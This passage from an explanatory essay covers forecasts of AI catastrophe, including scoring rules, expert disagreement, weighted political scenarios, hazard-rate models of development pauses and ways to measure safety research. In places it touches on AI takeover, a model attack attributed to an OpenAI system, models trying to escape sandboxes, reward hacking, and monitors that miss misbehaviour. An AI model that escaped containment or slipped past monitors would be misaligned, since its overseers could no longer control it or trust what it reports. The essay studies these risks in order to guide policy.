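Different people answered the two questions, so no one person may have held both views. Still, the forecasters as a group evidently didn't think a good future required a solution before AGI.

### The case against using the numbers

Christiano treats his 50-50 estimate of the risk as a subjective opinion. He admits that he has no model or reference class to base it on, and says that someone else might put the risk at 10% or 90%.

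Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They point out that a forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past cases or derive it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid on a known path. Neither is possible for extinction from AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good anyone's judgement is on such a question. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base burdensome restrictions on these estimates.

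To see why measuring is so difficult, consider how forecasters earn trust on ordinary questions. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score also rewards forecasts that are close to the outcome. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

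It takes a very long time to build a good track record in forecasting rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 possible disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. Even if the second is right and the disasters are independent, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them happens, in which case the first forecaster will score better. Human extinction can happen at most once, and nobody would be left afterward to score the forecasts.

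Questions about extinction also give forecasters a bad incentive. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction and says so gets a Brier score of 0.01 if humanity survives. If they say 0%, they get a perfect score of 0. Saying 0% hurts their score only if everyone dies, when scores no longer matter. So Metaculus forecasters may believe the 1% estimate for extinction after AGI, but concern for their reputations would lead them to the same answer even if they didn't.

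Some forecasts are also less reliable because few people contributed to them. For a 2023 workshop on AI policy, Metaculus brought together about twenty experts and professional forecasters, but on average only five or six answered each question. The organisers warned that the results had "low to moderate resilience", meaning that a little more information or thought could have changed them considerably.

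These are strong reasons not to treat the estimates as measurements. Christiano accepts most of them but still calls for immediate action, while Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to hold back from restrictions with serious downsides. They disagree about who has to prove their case, and the estimates alone can't settle that. A government that waits for a reliable probability is in practice letting development continue, but if it restricts AI without one, it may give up large benefits for nothing.

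### Questions that people can score

Forecasters can get around part of the problem by asking whether something will happen within a few years. In September 2025, NMorrison's question page showed a 64% forecast that a leading AI lab would have no internal safety team in 2026. By June the question had resolved Yes, giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.13. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One result proves very little, but a few hundred would show whose judgement about AI companies to trust.

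Short-term questions whose answers bear on the long-term risk are harder to find. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasts, looked for them from May 2022 to October 2023 using conditional trees. To build one, experts name earlier events that would change their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, then estimate that probability with and without each event. A question about an event is informative if the two estimates differ a lot and the event is neither almost certain nor almost impossible.

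FRI also ran the best available test of whether people disagree only because they are answering different questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 participants discussed the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put it at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on ordinary questions, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its mind much during the project. The estimates still differed by a factor of more than 160 when both groups used the same definition and date, so most of this disagreement is about the risk itself.

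Participants then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. For a typical pair of opponents, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%. The expected change can be this small even if a surprise would have a large effect. Suppose a sceptic's estimate is 0.12% and would rise to 5% after a certain warning sign, but the sceptic sees only a 1% chance of that sign appearing. The sceptic is then 99% confident that it won't appear and that the estimate will fall slightly, to 0.07%. Both sides mostly expect the next few years to fit what they already believe. If they are right about how they would react, most of the disagreement will remain in 2030 even with the best short-term evidence.

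Past accuracy hasn't settled the dispute either. In a larger FRI tournament in 2022, both superforecasters and experts gave less than a 10% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because they may be underestimating how fast AI improves. But FRI found no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, and a forecaster who was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right that a capable AI won't kill everyone.

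Even good forecasters can give uninformative answers if the question is badly designed. In FRI's later survey, experts were asked to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* survey, according to a critic's post of that name, is that nobody could answer "none of these". An expert who expects even less progress than in the slow scenario still has to choose it, and readers will take this as support for that scenario. In *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a commenter says that his response to a statement that benchmarks will become useless could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement, depending on whether it covers 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks and how useless they must become.

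A precise forecasting question about alignment may leave out what people most want to know. *Long list of AI questions* proposes that a "resolution council" give its best estimate when the facts alone don't decide the answer. But the council could not check whether a method would work on a superintelligence, so forecasters asked that question would only be predicting the council's opinion.

Policymakers don't always need to know which estimate is right. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even the sceptics' 0.12% would mean an expected loss of about ten million lives (0.0012 × 8.2 billion), enough to justify far more research than the field now does if the research has a reasonable chance of helping. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that 0.12% is as unreliable as 20%, and that multiplying any invented probability by eight billion gives an alarming number. This is a fair objection to the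 calculation, but a less persuasive one against cheap measures such as monitoring models during training, which would also have helped against the attack on Hugging Face. For a long halt to AI development, it matters a great deal whether the risk is nearer to 20% or to 0.12%, because the costs are so large.

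## The chance that institutions will act

A company that delays a model to make it safer bears the cost itself, and a rival that carries on may gain from the delay. A technical solution may therefore not prevent the harm, because every developer whose systems could cause that harm has to use the solution, even if it is expensive for them. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of adopting a method, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

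Each developer's decision depends partly on what the others do. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that American companies were about six months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose an alignment method delays each new model by three months. The leading American company can use it and stay ahead. If the delay is nine months and a Chinese developer skips the method, the American company falls three months behind, so it may reject a method it knows works. A government can change that decision by requiring every company in the country to use the method, and an international agreement can extend the requirement to companies abroad.

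### A sum over levels of political will

To include this in a forecast, one can list the possible levels of political will, w₁ to wₙ, and weight the chance of success at each level by the chance of reaching that level:

P(success) = P(w₁) × P(success | w₁) + … + P(wₙ) × P(success | wₙ).

The levels must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.

Greenblatt and five co-authors describe such levels in *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, released in July 2026. Their plans range from strong international coordination to a race in which companies get little support for safety. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports the authors' estimates. Lifland estimated the chances of success, defined as avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, but says he is "very much not confident" in the exact values. Five of the authors, including Lifland and Greenblatt,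 estimated how likely each plan is to happen. The example weights in the table are invented but lie within the authors' ranges.

| Plan | What happens | Authors' odds that it happens | Example weight | Chance of avoiding takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify | 3–15% | 10% | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends its longer lead on safety | 8–15% | 12% | 50% |
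| C+ | The US slows its own companies through regulation | 8–25% | 18% | 45% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety, without regulation | 10–20% | 15% | 40% |
| D | Companies race, but spend at least 1% of their resources on safety | 25–50% | 35% | 25% |

The five plans contribute

0.10 × 0.72 + 0.12 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.36.

The weights add up to 90%, and the other 10% covers everything else, such as an indefinite halt or a race with even less spending on safety. That 10% adds between zero and ten percentage points to the chance of avoiding a takeover, so the overall chance is between 36% and 46%.

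The sum also helps to compare ways of improving the odds. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would add 4.7 points to the total, and raising the chance of success under Plan D from 25% to 35% would add 3.5. Safety research that a company can use during a race may therefore be worth nearly as much as a large diplomatic success, because a race is the most likely case.

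The forecasters disagree about how much political will matters. All of them put the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A at between 70% and 81%. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo puts it at 10% and Greenblatt at 55%. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would therefore improve the odds by at least 60 points in Kokotajlo's view, but by at most 26 in Greenblatt's. They disagree about how dangerous a race would be, but their political forecasts are almost the same, with Kokotajlo giving Plan D a 30% chance of happening and Greenblatt 28%.

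Political will may also depend on how hard alignment is. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is hard, there are more frightening incidents, so governments act 30% of the time, compared with 10% if it is easy. Suppose also that government action raises the chance of success from 70% to 95% if alignment is easy and from 15% to 60% if it is hard, an average gain of 35 points. Success is then 69% likely when governments act and 46% likely when they don't, a gap of only 23 points. The gap understates the average effect of government action because alignment is hard in three quarters of the cases where governments act.

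### Promises, laws and the pacing letter

In February 2026, under competitive pressure, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a change Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is strong evidence against relying on voluntary commitments because, according to Coxon, Anthropic's staff believe no rival would be as careful.

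The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar weakness. Six American companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press described this as a promise to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. A company that keeps the promise while doing so is easy can therefore still break it when a rival catches up.

There is also evidence that AI companies want someone to slow them all down. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Hamamoto reports that it asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed the letter. He found this very encouraging because, until recently, the companies had basically said they would follow Plan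 D.

Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, but neither company promised to slow down alone.

A company can support the letter and the essay and still race, because it may want everyone to slow down but not want to be the only one that does. So the letter and the essay are fairly good evidence that companies would accept a rule that also bound their rivals, but poor evidence that they will slow down without one.

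State laws come closer to such a rule because companies can't opt out. Some new ones make audits mandatory, and New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. An audit can reveal that a developer isn't using a safety method, but it doesn't by itself make the developer use one. An American state also has little influence over a developer in China. In September, the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, CBS News reported, but neither country committed to slowing down. In November, Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, still thought AI development was unlikely to slow soon, according to BetaKit.

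How far should such events move a forecast? Suppose someone gives Plan A a 10% chance and then learns of the accord. If the accord was twice as likely in a world heading for Plan A as in any other, the chance rises to

0.10 × 2 / (0.10 × 2 + 0.90) ≈ 0.18.

But companies may also sign voluntary accords to prevent stricter laws. If that makes the accord equally likely with or without Plan A, the chance should stay at 10%. The US–China channel is probably better evidence for Plan A than the accord, because a verified slowdown would require the two governments to talk and a race would not.

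### Whether the US and China could make a deal

AI 2040 says negotiations could fail over inspections. In its short scenarios for Plans B and C, the US refuses to let China inspect US data centres, and China won't accept a deal it can't verify.

Plan A is designed to work without trust between the US and China. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a late-July interview with Kokotajlo. Verification equipment might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Under the plan, the US could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China could build its own in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's new data centres without attacking the other's territory, and a country that cheated would lose most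 of the computing power it had gained since signing.

The equipment is cheap compared with the trillions of dollars at stake, so the main obstacle is political. Reed Albergotti of Semafor writes that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that most politicians see AI and China as separate issues, so they would not think of a deal with China as the answer to worries about AI. And a government that did come to believe in superintelligence might take over the companies instead. The example weights leave only 10% for that and every other unlisted outcome, which may be too little.

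Kokotajlo's best argument for a deal appeals to self-interest. A country can be fairly sure that its own nuclear weapons won't turn on it, but nobody can say the same of superintelligence. Superintelligence might also be very useful to a president who wanted to become a dictator at home, which nuclear weapons would hardly be. Many people in each country therefore have reasons to want limits on their own side's AI. He also points out that the US and the Soviet Union coordinated closely during the Second World War, even while Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. That shows that rivals can cooperate without trust, but both countries were sure their common enemy was dangerous, and many politicians still doubt that superintelligence is.

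Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first. He told Lawfare that China is more likely to join a system that already works in America, and that voters want regulation whatever China does. On 5 August his group proposed several possible rules, which Hamamoto summarises. One would require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders can see. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. On 30 September Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies use around half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly.

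Regulation of this kind would mean Plan C+. On Lifland's figures, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C+ adds 2.0 points to the overall chance, while moving them to Plan A adds 4.7. Campaigning for domestic rules is therefore the better choice only if they are more than twice as easy to get as Plan A. They could be, and the comparison leaves out the chance that domestic rules later lead to an agreement with China.

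### How quickly policy can change

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026, and the companies signed the White House accord eleven weeks later. Policy forecasts have to be updated just as quickly. According to Lawfare's introduction to the 3 August interview, Kokotajlo changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers adopt Plan A less than a month after publishing it. 80,000 Hours gives the authors' range as 5–20%, higher than the 3–15% in the table, but the higher range also covers anything similar to Plan A.

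A forecaster who expects incidents should include them from the start. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a very serious AI incident in the next two years, and that the chance of strong government action is 20% after such an incident and 4% without one. The estimate today should be

0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12.

The estimate should rise to 20% if the incident happens and fall to 4% if two years pass without one. The decrease is easy to forget because no event prompts it.

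Binding rules usually take longer than statements. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. New York had finalised the RAISE Act by April 2026, at least eight months before it takes effect. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it more than quadruples in eight months.

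There are also few precedents. The closest are arms control agreements. Hamamoto reports that Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to AI 2040, uses them to argue that a deal might collapse. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, held for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A needs an agreement to hold from 2029 to 2040. With so few cases, a forecaster could reasonably expect it to break down within a couple of years or to last until 2040.

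### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A published forecast of what governments will do can directly influence those governments. Axios' *First look* notes that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario about a race to superintelligence. By contrast, an estimate of how hard a mathematical problem is doesn't change its difficulty, though it may affect how many people work on it.

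A forecast can be self-fulfilling. Suppose diplomats prepare for an AI agreement only if experts give it at least a 10% chance, and the chance is 20% if they prepare and 3% if they don't. A published forecast of 3% would be correct because nobody would prepare, and a forecast of 20% would also be correct because diplomats would. Experts therefore can't choose between the two forecasts on accuracy alone.

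Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* answers the objection that the plan will never happen with "Not with that attitude." This is a good reply if pessimism is one of the obstacles, as it is for the diplomats, but a poor one if China would refuse regardless of what anyone believed. Optimism can also do harm, for example by persuading a government to wait for an agreement with China instead of regulating its own companies.

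A warning can become inaccurate because people act on it. Suppose a government restricts AI whenever experts put the risk of catastrophe at 20% or more, and that this lowers the risk from 30% to 8%. If the experts publish 30%, the government acts and the risk falls to 8%, but it stays at 30% if they publish 8%. In this example, any estimate they publish will be wrong. If they publish 30% and no catastrophe follows, people may accuse them of exaggerating, even though their warning lowered the risk.

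A single risk forecast that includes a guess about the government's response is of little use to the government, because the guess is about its own decision. Experts can instead publish two conditional forecasts, such as a 30% risk if the government does nothing and an 8% risk if it restricts AI. Both stay correct whatever the government decides, and the difference between them shows that acting would lower the risk by 22 percentage points.

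Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people will probably solve alignment in time "if we do Plan A really well", but his overall view was "no, we are not going to solve these problems in time". He is pessimistic mainly because he doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A. When Axios raised the political obstacles, he said it was still good to recommend what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

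Conditional forecasts have to state their conditions precisely. "If governments act" could mean a voluntary accord or a verified halt to training, and Lifland's estimates of the chance of success under Plan C+ and Plan A differ by 27 percentage points. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody observes what would have happened under policies governments didn't choose.

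## How much safety extra time buys

A slowdown lowers the risk of catastrophe only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. It also means people spend more time living with models that may already be dangerous. One can compare the two effects using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet.

Adding up the hazard over a whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. If each of n short stretches has a hazard of H/n, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)^n. This approaches e^(−H) as the stretches get shorter, so

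P(catastrophe) = 1 − e^(−H).

For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 and an 11% chance of catastrophe. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln 0.25, or 1.386. Halving that hazard lowers the chance to 50%, not 37.5%, and halving it again lowers the chance to 29%.

### A cap of 1% a month

The 75% comes from an example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that Kokotajlo's group published in August 2026. In the example, going from the automated coder to an AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks takes a year and a half at full speed, and that period carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Good regulation would lower the chance to about 40%, a cumulative hazard of 0.511, while keeping the US ahead of China. The group estimates that China would take about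 a year to catch up if American companies halted.

Under this regulation, outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk each company creates. The government would set a limit, such as a 1% existential risk per company per month. If three leading companies each stayed at 1%, the combined hazard would be 3% a month, or 0.54 over 18 months, which gives a 42% chance of catastrophe. The group itself calls this limit enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, almost 14,000 times as high.

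A monthly cap limits how fast the risk builds up, but not the total risk. If the three companies stayed at the cap for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 59%. The group still prefers a cap on risk to fixed limits on computing power, because fixed limits give most of the extra time while models are fairly weak. It would rather have that time later, when models are more dangerous but also more useful for safety research. It concedes that a cap works only if the assessors are competent and can resist pressure from the companies.

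### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of danger, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, and it grows with the time the model has to act against its developers. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes.

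In an invented example, the state and step hazards each contribute 0.36 to the cumulative hazard over 18 months, for a 51% chance of catastrophe. If developers take 36 months to make the same advance and learn nothing about safety, the state hazard doubles to 0.72. The step hazard stays at 0.36, because twice as many months each add half as much. The chance of catastrophe rises to 66%. Safety research would have to cut the total hazard over the 36 months by more than a third to bring that chance below the original 51%.

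A complete pause removes the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but models already in operation remain just as dangerous until researchers make them safer.

### How productive safety research must be

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a company that divides its growing computing power between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. The hazard rate in his model is

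(state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of ln 2 (about 0.69) in S halves the hazard, both for the current model and for later ones. What nobody knows is the productivity of safety research, meaning how fast S grows for a given amount of research.

To get a number, Gan works backwards from the AI Futures Project's example. He represents the proposed regulation as a one-year pause at the start, during which the company does its usual amount of safety research. To lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, each month of research then has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. After twelve months, 35.6% of it is left, and the pause itself adds a hazard of 0.018:

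1.386 × 0.356 + 0.018 ≈ 0.511.

Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a limit on the risk and a limit on the delay. In his scenario the three companies together may not exceed a hazard of 0.0492 a month, about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, the last and strongest model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, enough for a 94% chance of catastrophe within a single month. Safety knowledge therefore has to reduce the hazard by a factor of

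2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57,

which is about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 ≈ 57. If the company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole reduction would take about 17.2 months.

The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and the 12 months of delay that its lead over a rival allows. If safety research were less productive than Gan assumes, the 17.2 months would grow in proportion. They would fill the whole 30 months at a productivity of

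17.2 / 30 ≈ 0.57

times the assumed value. Below that, no policy can keep both promises. At half the assumed productivity, for instance, the company would need 34 months.

A productivity of 0.57 times the assumed value may still be too low, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the stronger models. Gan also describes a policy that covers both safety research and building the models. The company spends the first year on safety research alone, while its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the full-speed development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. Gan leaves open whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69.

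### How much the result depends on judgement

None of the main inputs was measured. The AI Futures Project says it is highly uncertain and gives its figures only "for the sake of example". Gan had to add his own assumptions, including that three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. He also assumes that giving safety research 20 times as much computing power makes it only 2.74 times as fast. This assumption determines the figure of 2.9 months per halving.

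Gan's method may overstate how productive safety research is. He attributes the whole improvement from 75% to 40% to a year of research, but the AI Futures Project expects its regulation to work partly by encouraging companies to use safer designs and monitor their models more closely. If part of the improvement comes from those measures, the research removes less than 8.3% of the hazard per month.

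The danger may also be smaller. Gan mentions that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. If the chance is 25% instead of 75%, and the cap and productivity stay the same, the hazard would have to fall by a factor of 12 instead of 57. That would take 10.5 months, so 0.35 times the assumed productivity could be enough. But Gan lowers the cap along with the danger, which keeps the required productivity at 0.57 times the assumed level.

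A cap on monthly risk can raise the total risk if safety research is weak. Gan simulates companies that slow down just enough to stay under the cap. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, they fall 52 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 95% because the lower monthly risk lasts so much longer. In this simulation, he adjusts how dangerous the models are so that the risk at full speed stays at 75%. If research is half as productive as assumed, the cap raises the risk by 6.6 percentage points with this adjustment but lowers it by 5.4 points without it.

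### Why fast and slow progress both favour an early launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the most remaining years of life on average. Without superintelligence, people in his model die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year, which gives them another 40 years on average. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400, because superintelligence cures diseases and reverses ageing. A failed launch kills everyone. The chance of failure starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r as safety research advances. The best time to wait is

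t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Put differently, people should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The table gives this threshold along with some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
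|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

If safety research progresses slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. If the risk of a failed launch is 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year, a year's delay raises the chance of success from 50% to 50.5%, but about 2.5% of the people alive today would die during that year and miss the benefits. If progress is fast, waiting is well worth it, but a year or two removes most of the risk. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate, because each further year still helps noticeably and many years are needed.

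A short recommended delay can mean that safety research is going very well or very badly. Someone who starts from a 50% risk would wait about a year if the risk fell by 99% a year, then launch at a risk of 0.5%. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, the same person would launch immediately, at a risk of 50%.

### Whether to pause early or late

Safety research will probably advance faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after an AI system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. He assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year, followed by diminishing returns. Under most of his assumptions, the best plan includes a pause of some months or a few years at that point, before full deployment. In some cases, it also includes speeding up development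 beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, the best time for a one-year pause is at the beginning, when the automated coder arrives. A pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, because what researchers learn protects people from every later model. In the last month or two of the 18 months, another month of pause would raise the risk, because the current model is already very dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer.

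Part of this difference comes from how useful early research is. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer works by the end, Gan's best starting date for a pause moves to the tenth month. But pausing then leaves a 27% risk, only three percentage points below the 30% left by pausing at the start.

Bostrom and Gan also assume different things about how dangerous an unreleased model is. In Bostrom's basic model, an AGI does no harm before its launch, so people can take their time studying it, and the harm from waiting is that people die of ordinary causes in the meantime. In Gan's model, an AGI is dangerous as soon as it is operating. The attack on Hugging Face supports Gan's assumption, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model responsible. Bostrom also considers a version in which the world becomes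 more dangerous once AGI is available, and the best pauses in that version are shorter.

Bostrom warns that chips and better algorithms may accumulate during a pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. But Gan finds that a one-year pause at the start would lower the risk by almost five points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the company would have more computing power afterwards and would pass through the dangerous levels faster. If the company instead slowed its research throughout, the risk would rise by about five points. Both results assume that a given advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If sudden advances are more dangerous, as Bostrom fears, the company could lose the benefit of the pause by catching up too quickly.

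Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, including development moving to less careful countries and a temporary pause becoming permanent. He also thinks a pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good.

### Whose lives the launch date should serve

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He chose this restriction deliberately, left future generations for later work, and says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Many of his results still depend on the restriction.

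In his simplest model, launching superintelligence immediately raises average life expectancy even if it has a 97% chance of killing everyone. The remaining 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can expect otherwise. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

By the same arithmetic, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, provided that the survivors live for 1,400 years. Bostrom accepts in a footnote that his risk figure could also stand for the expected share of people killed. Hardly anyone would accept the certain deaths, and the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom can fairly answer that life expectancy is only one consideration. But under his model with safety progress,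 people would still launch at a 19% risk of extinction if that risk falls by 10% a year, so the objection applies there too.

Bostrom points out that people now alive don't all have the same interests either. By his formula, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with 60 years left to live should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to wait only four months.

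The results also change with how people value the future, even when the state of safety research is the same. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch at once. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, waiting 29 years is best. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, launching at once is best again.

A model by Damon Binder from 2021 takes humanity's survival as the goal instead. As Bostrom summarises it, Binder weighs the one-time risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that something else destroys humanity during the wait. Let Q(t) be the chance that a launch at time t goes well, and m the background hazard. Humanity then survives with probability Q(t) × e^(−mt), which is highest when

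Q′(t) / Q(t) = m.

People should therefore wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in the chance of a good launch exceeds the background hazard. If the risk of launching starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best wait is 29 years. Bostrom's formula gives eight months for the same risk and safety progress, because it uses the death rate of living people, about 2.5% a year, which is much higher than the chance that humanity dies out.

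Stephen McAleese made a similar comparison in 2022, arguing that a delay gives people more time to work on alignment but also prolongs other dangers that a superintelligence could reduce. A delay therefore tends to lower the total risk if AI accounts for a large part of that risk, and to raise it otherwise.

### Measuring the productivity of safety research

All these models depend on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which Gan points out nobody has measured. A regulator who promises both a cap and a deadline has to rule out low values, so an average estimate would not be enough for his purpose. Better evidence would also reduce the cost of the promise to customers. They would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services if the regulator could rule out only values below 0.69, but 4.1% if it could rule out everything below the value Gan assumes.

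Researchers can't observe the hazard of an AI takeover directly, but they can count less serious failures, such as attempts to leave a sandbox. A model might make such an attempt in one of every 1,000 test runs. If six months of work on the same model reduced the rate to one in 4,000, researchers would have halved it twice, or once every three months. This is close to the 2.9 months in Gan's scenario, although his figure requires all of a company's computing power.

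The researchers would then have to apply the same methods, unchanged, to the next model. If that model tried to escape in one of 1,000 runs without the methods and one of 2,000 with them, only one of the two halvings would have carried over. If half of the early knowledge stops working as capability rises, as in this example, Gan's policy of a year of safety research followed by development requires 1.07 times the assumed productivity instead of 0.69 times.

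Existing experiments suggest that research productivity differs greatly between problems. After at most two days of work on each problem, the best methods from Anthropic's automated researchers closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking but only 26% for sycophancy. If that gap measured the hazard, these methods would have halved it 4.6 times for reward hacking and 0.4 times for sycophancy. A catastrophe may well come from a problem on which researchers have made little progress, so average productivity across many problems could be badly misleading.

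A fall in recorded escape attempts, like a fall in detected cheating, may only mean that monitoring has weakened, which would make research look more productive than it is. Developers can check by planting known misbehaviour and measuring how much of it the monitors catch.

A good measurement would also show how much safety research speeds up capability. In Gan's main scenario, the cap lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10.5 percentage points. If a fifth of the computing power for safety research also advances capability, the same kind of cap raises that chance by 24 points. Outsiders can hardly measure this while companies keep the work secret. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to publish most of the code and results they count as safety research. A company that used its safety computing power to build stronger models would then have to share its discoveries with rivals.

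## Assessing the risk before going ahead

However quickly safety research advances, someone eventually has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bomb, faced such a decision in 1942. Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley what the bomb would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can react and release a lot of energy, so the heat of the explosion might start a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. In a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, says that Robert Oppenheimer alerted his superior, Arthur Compton, while Bethe worked through the problem and found ignition "incredibly unlikely".

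### The atmospheric ignition calculation

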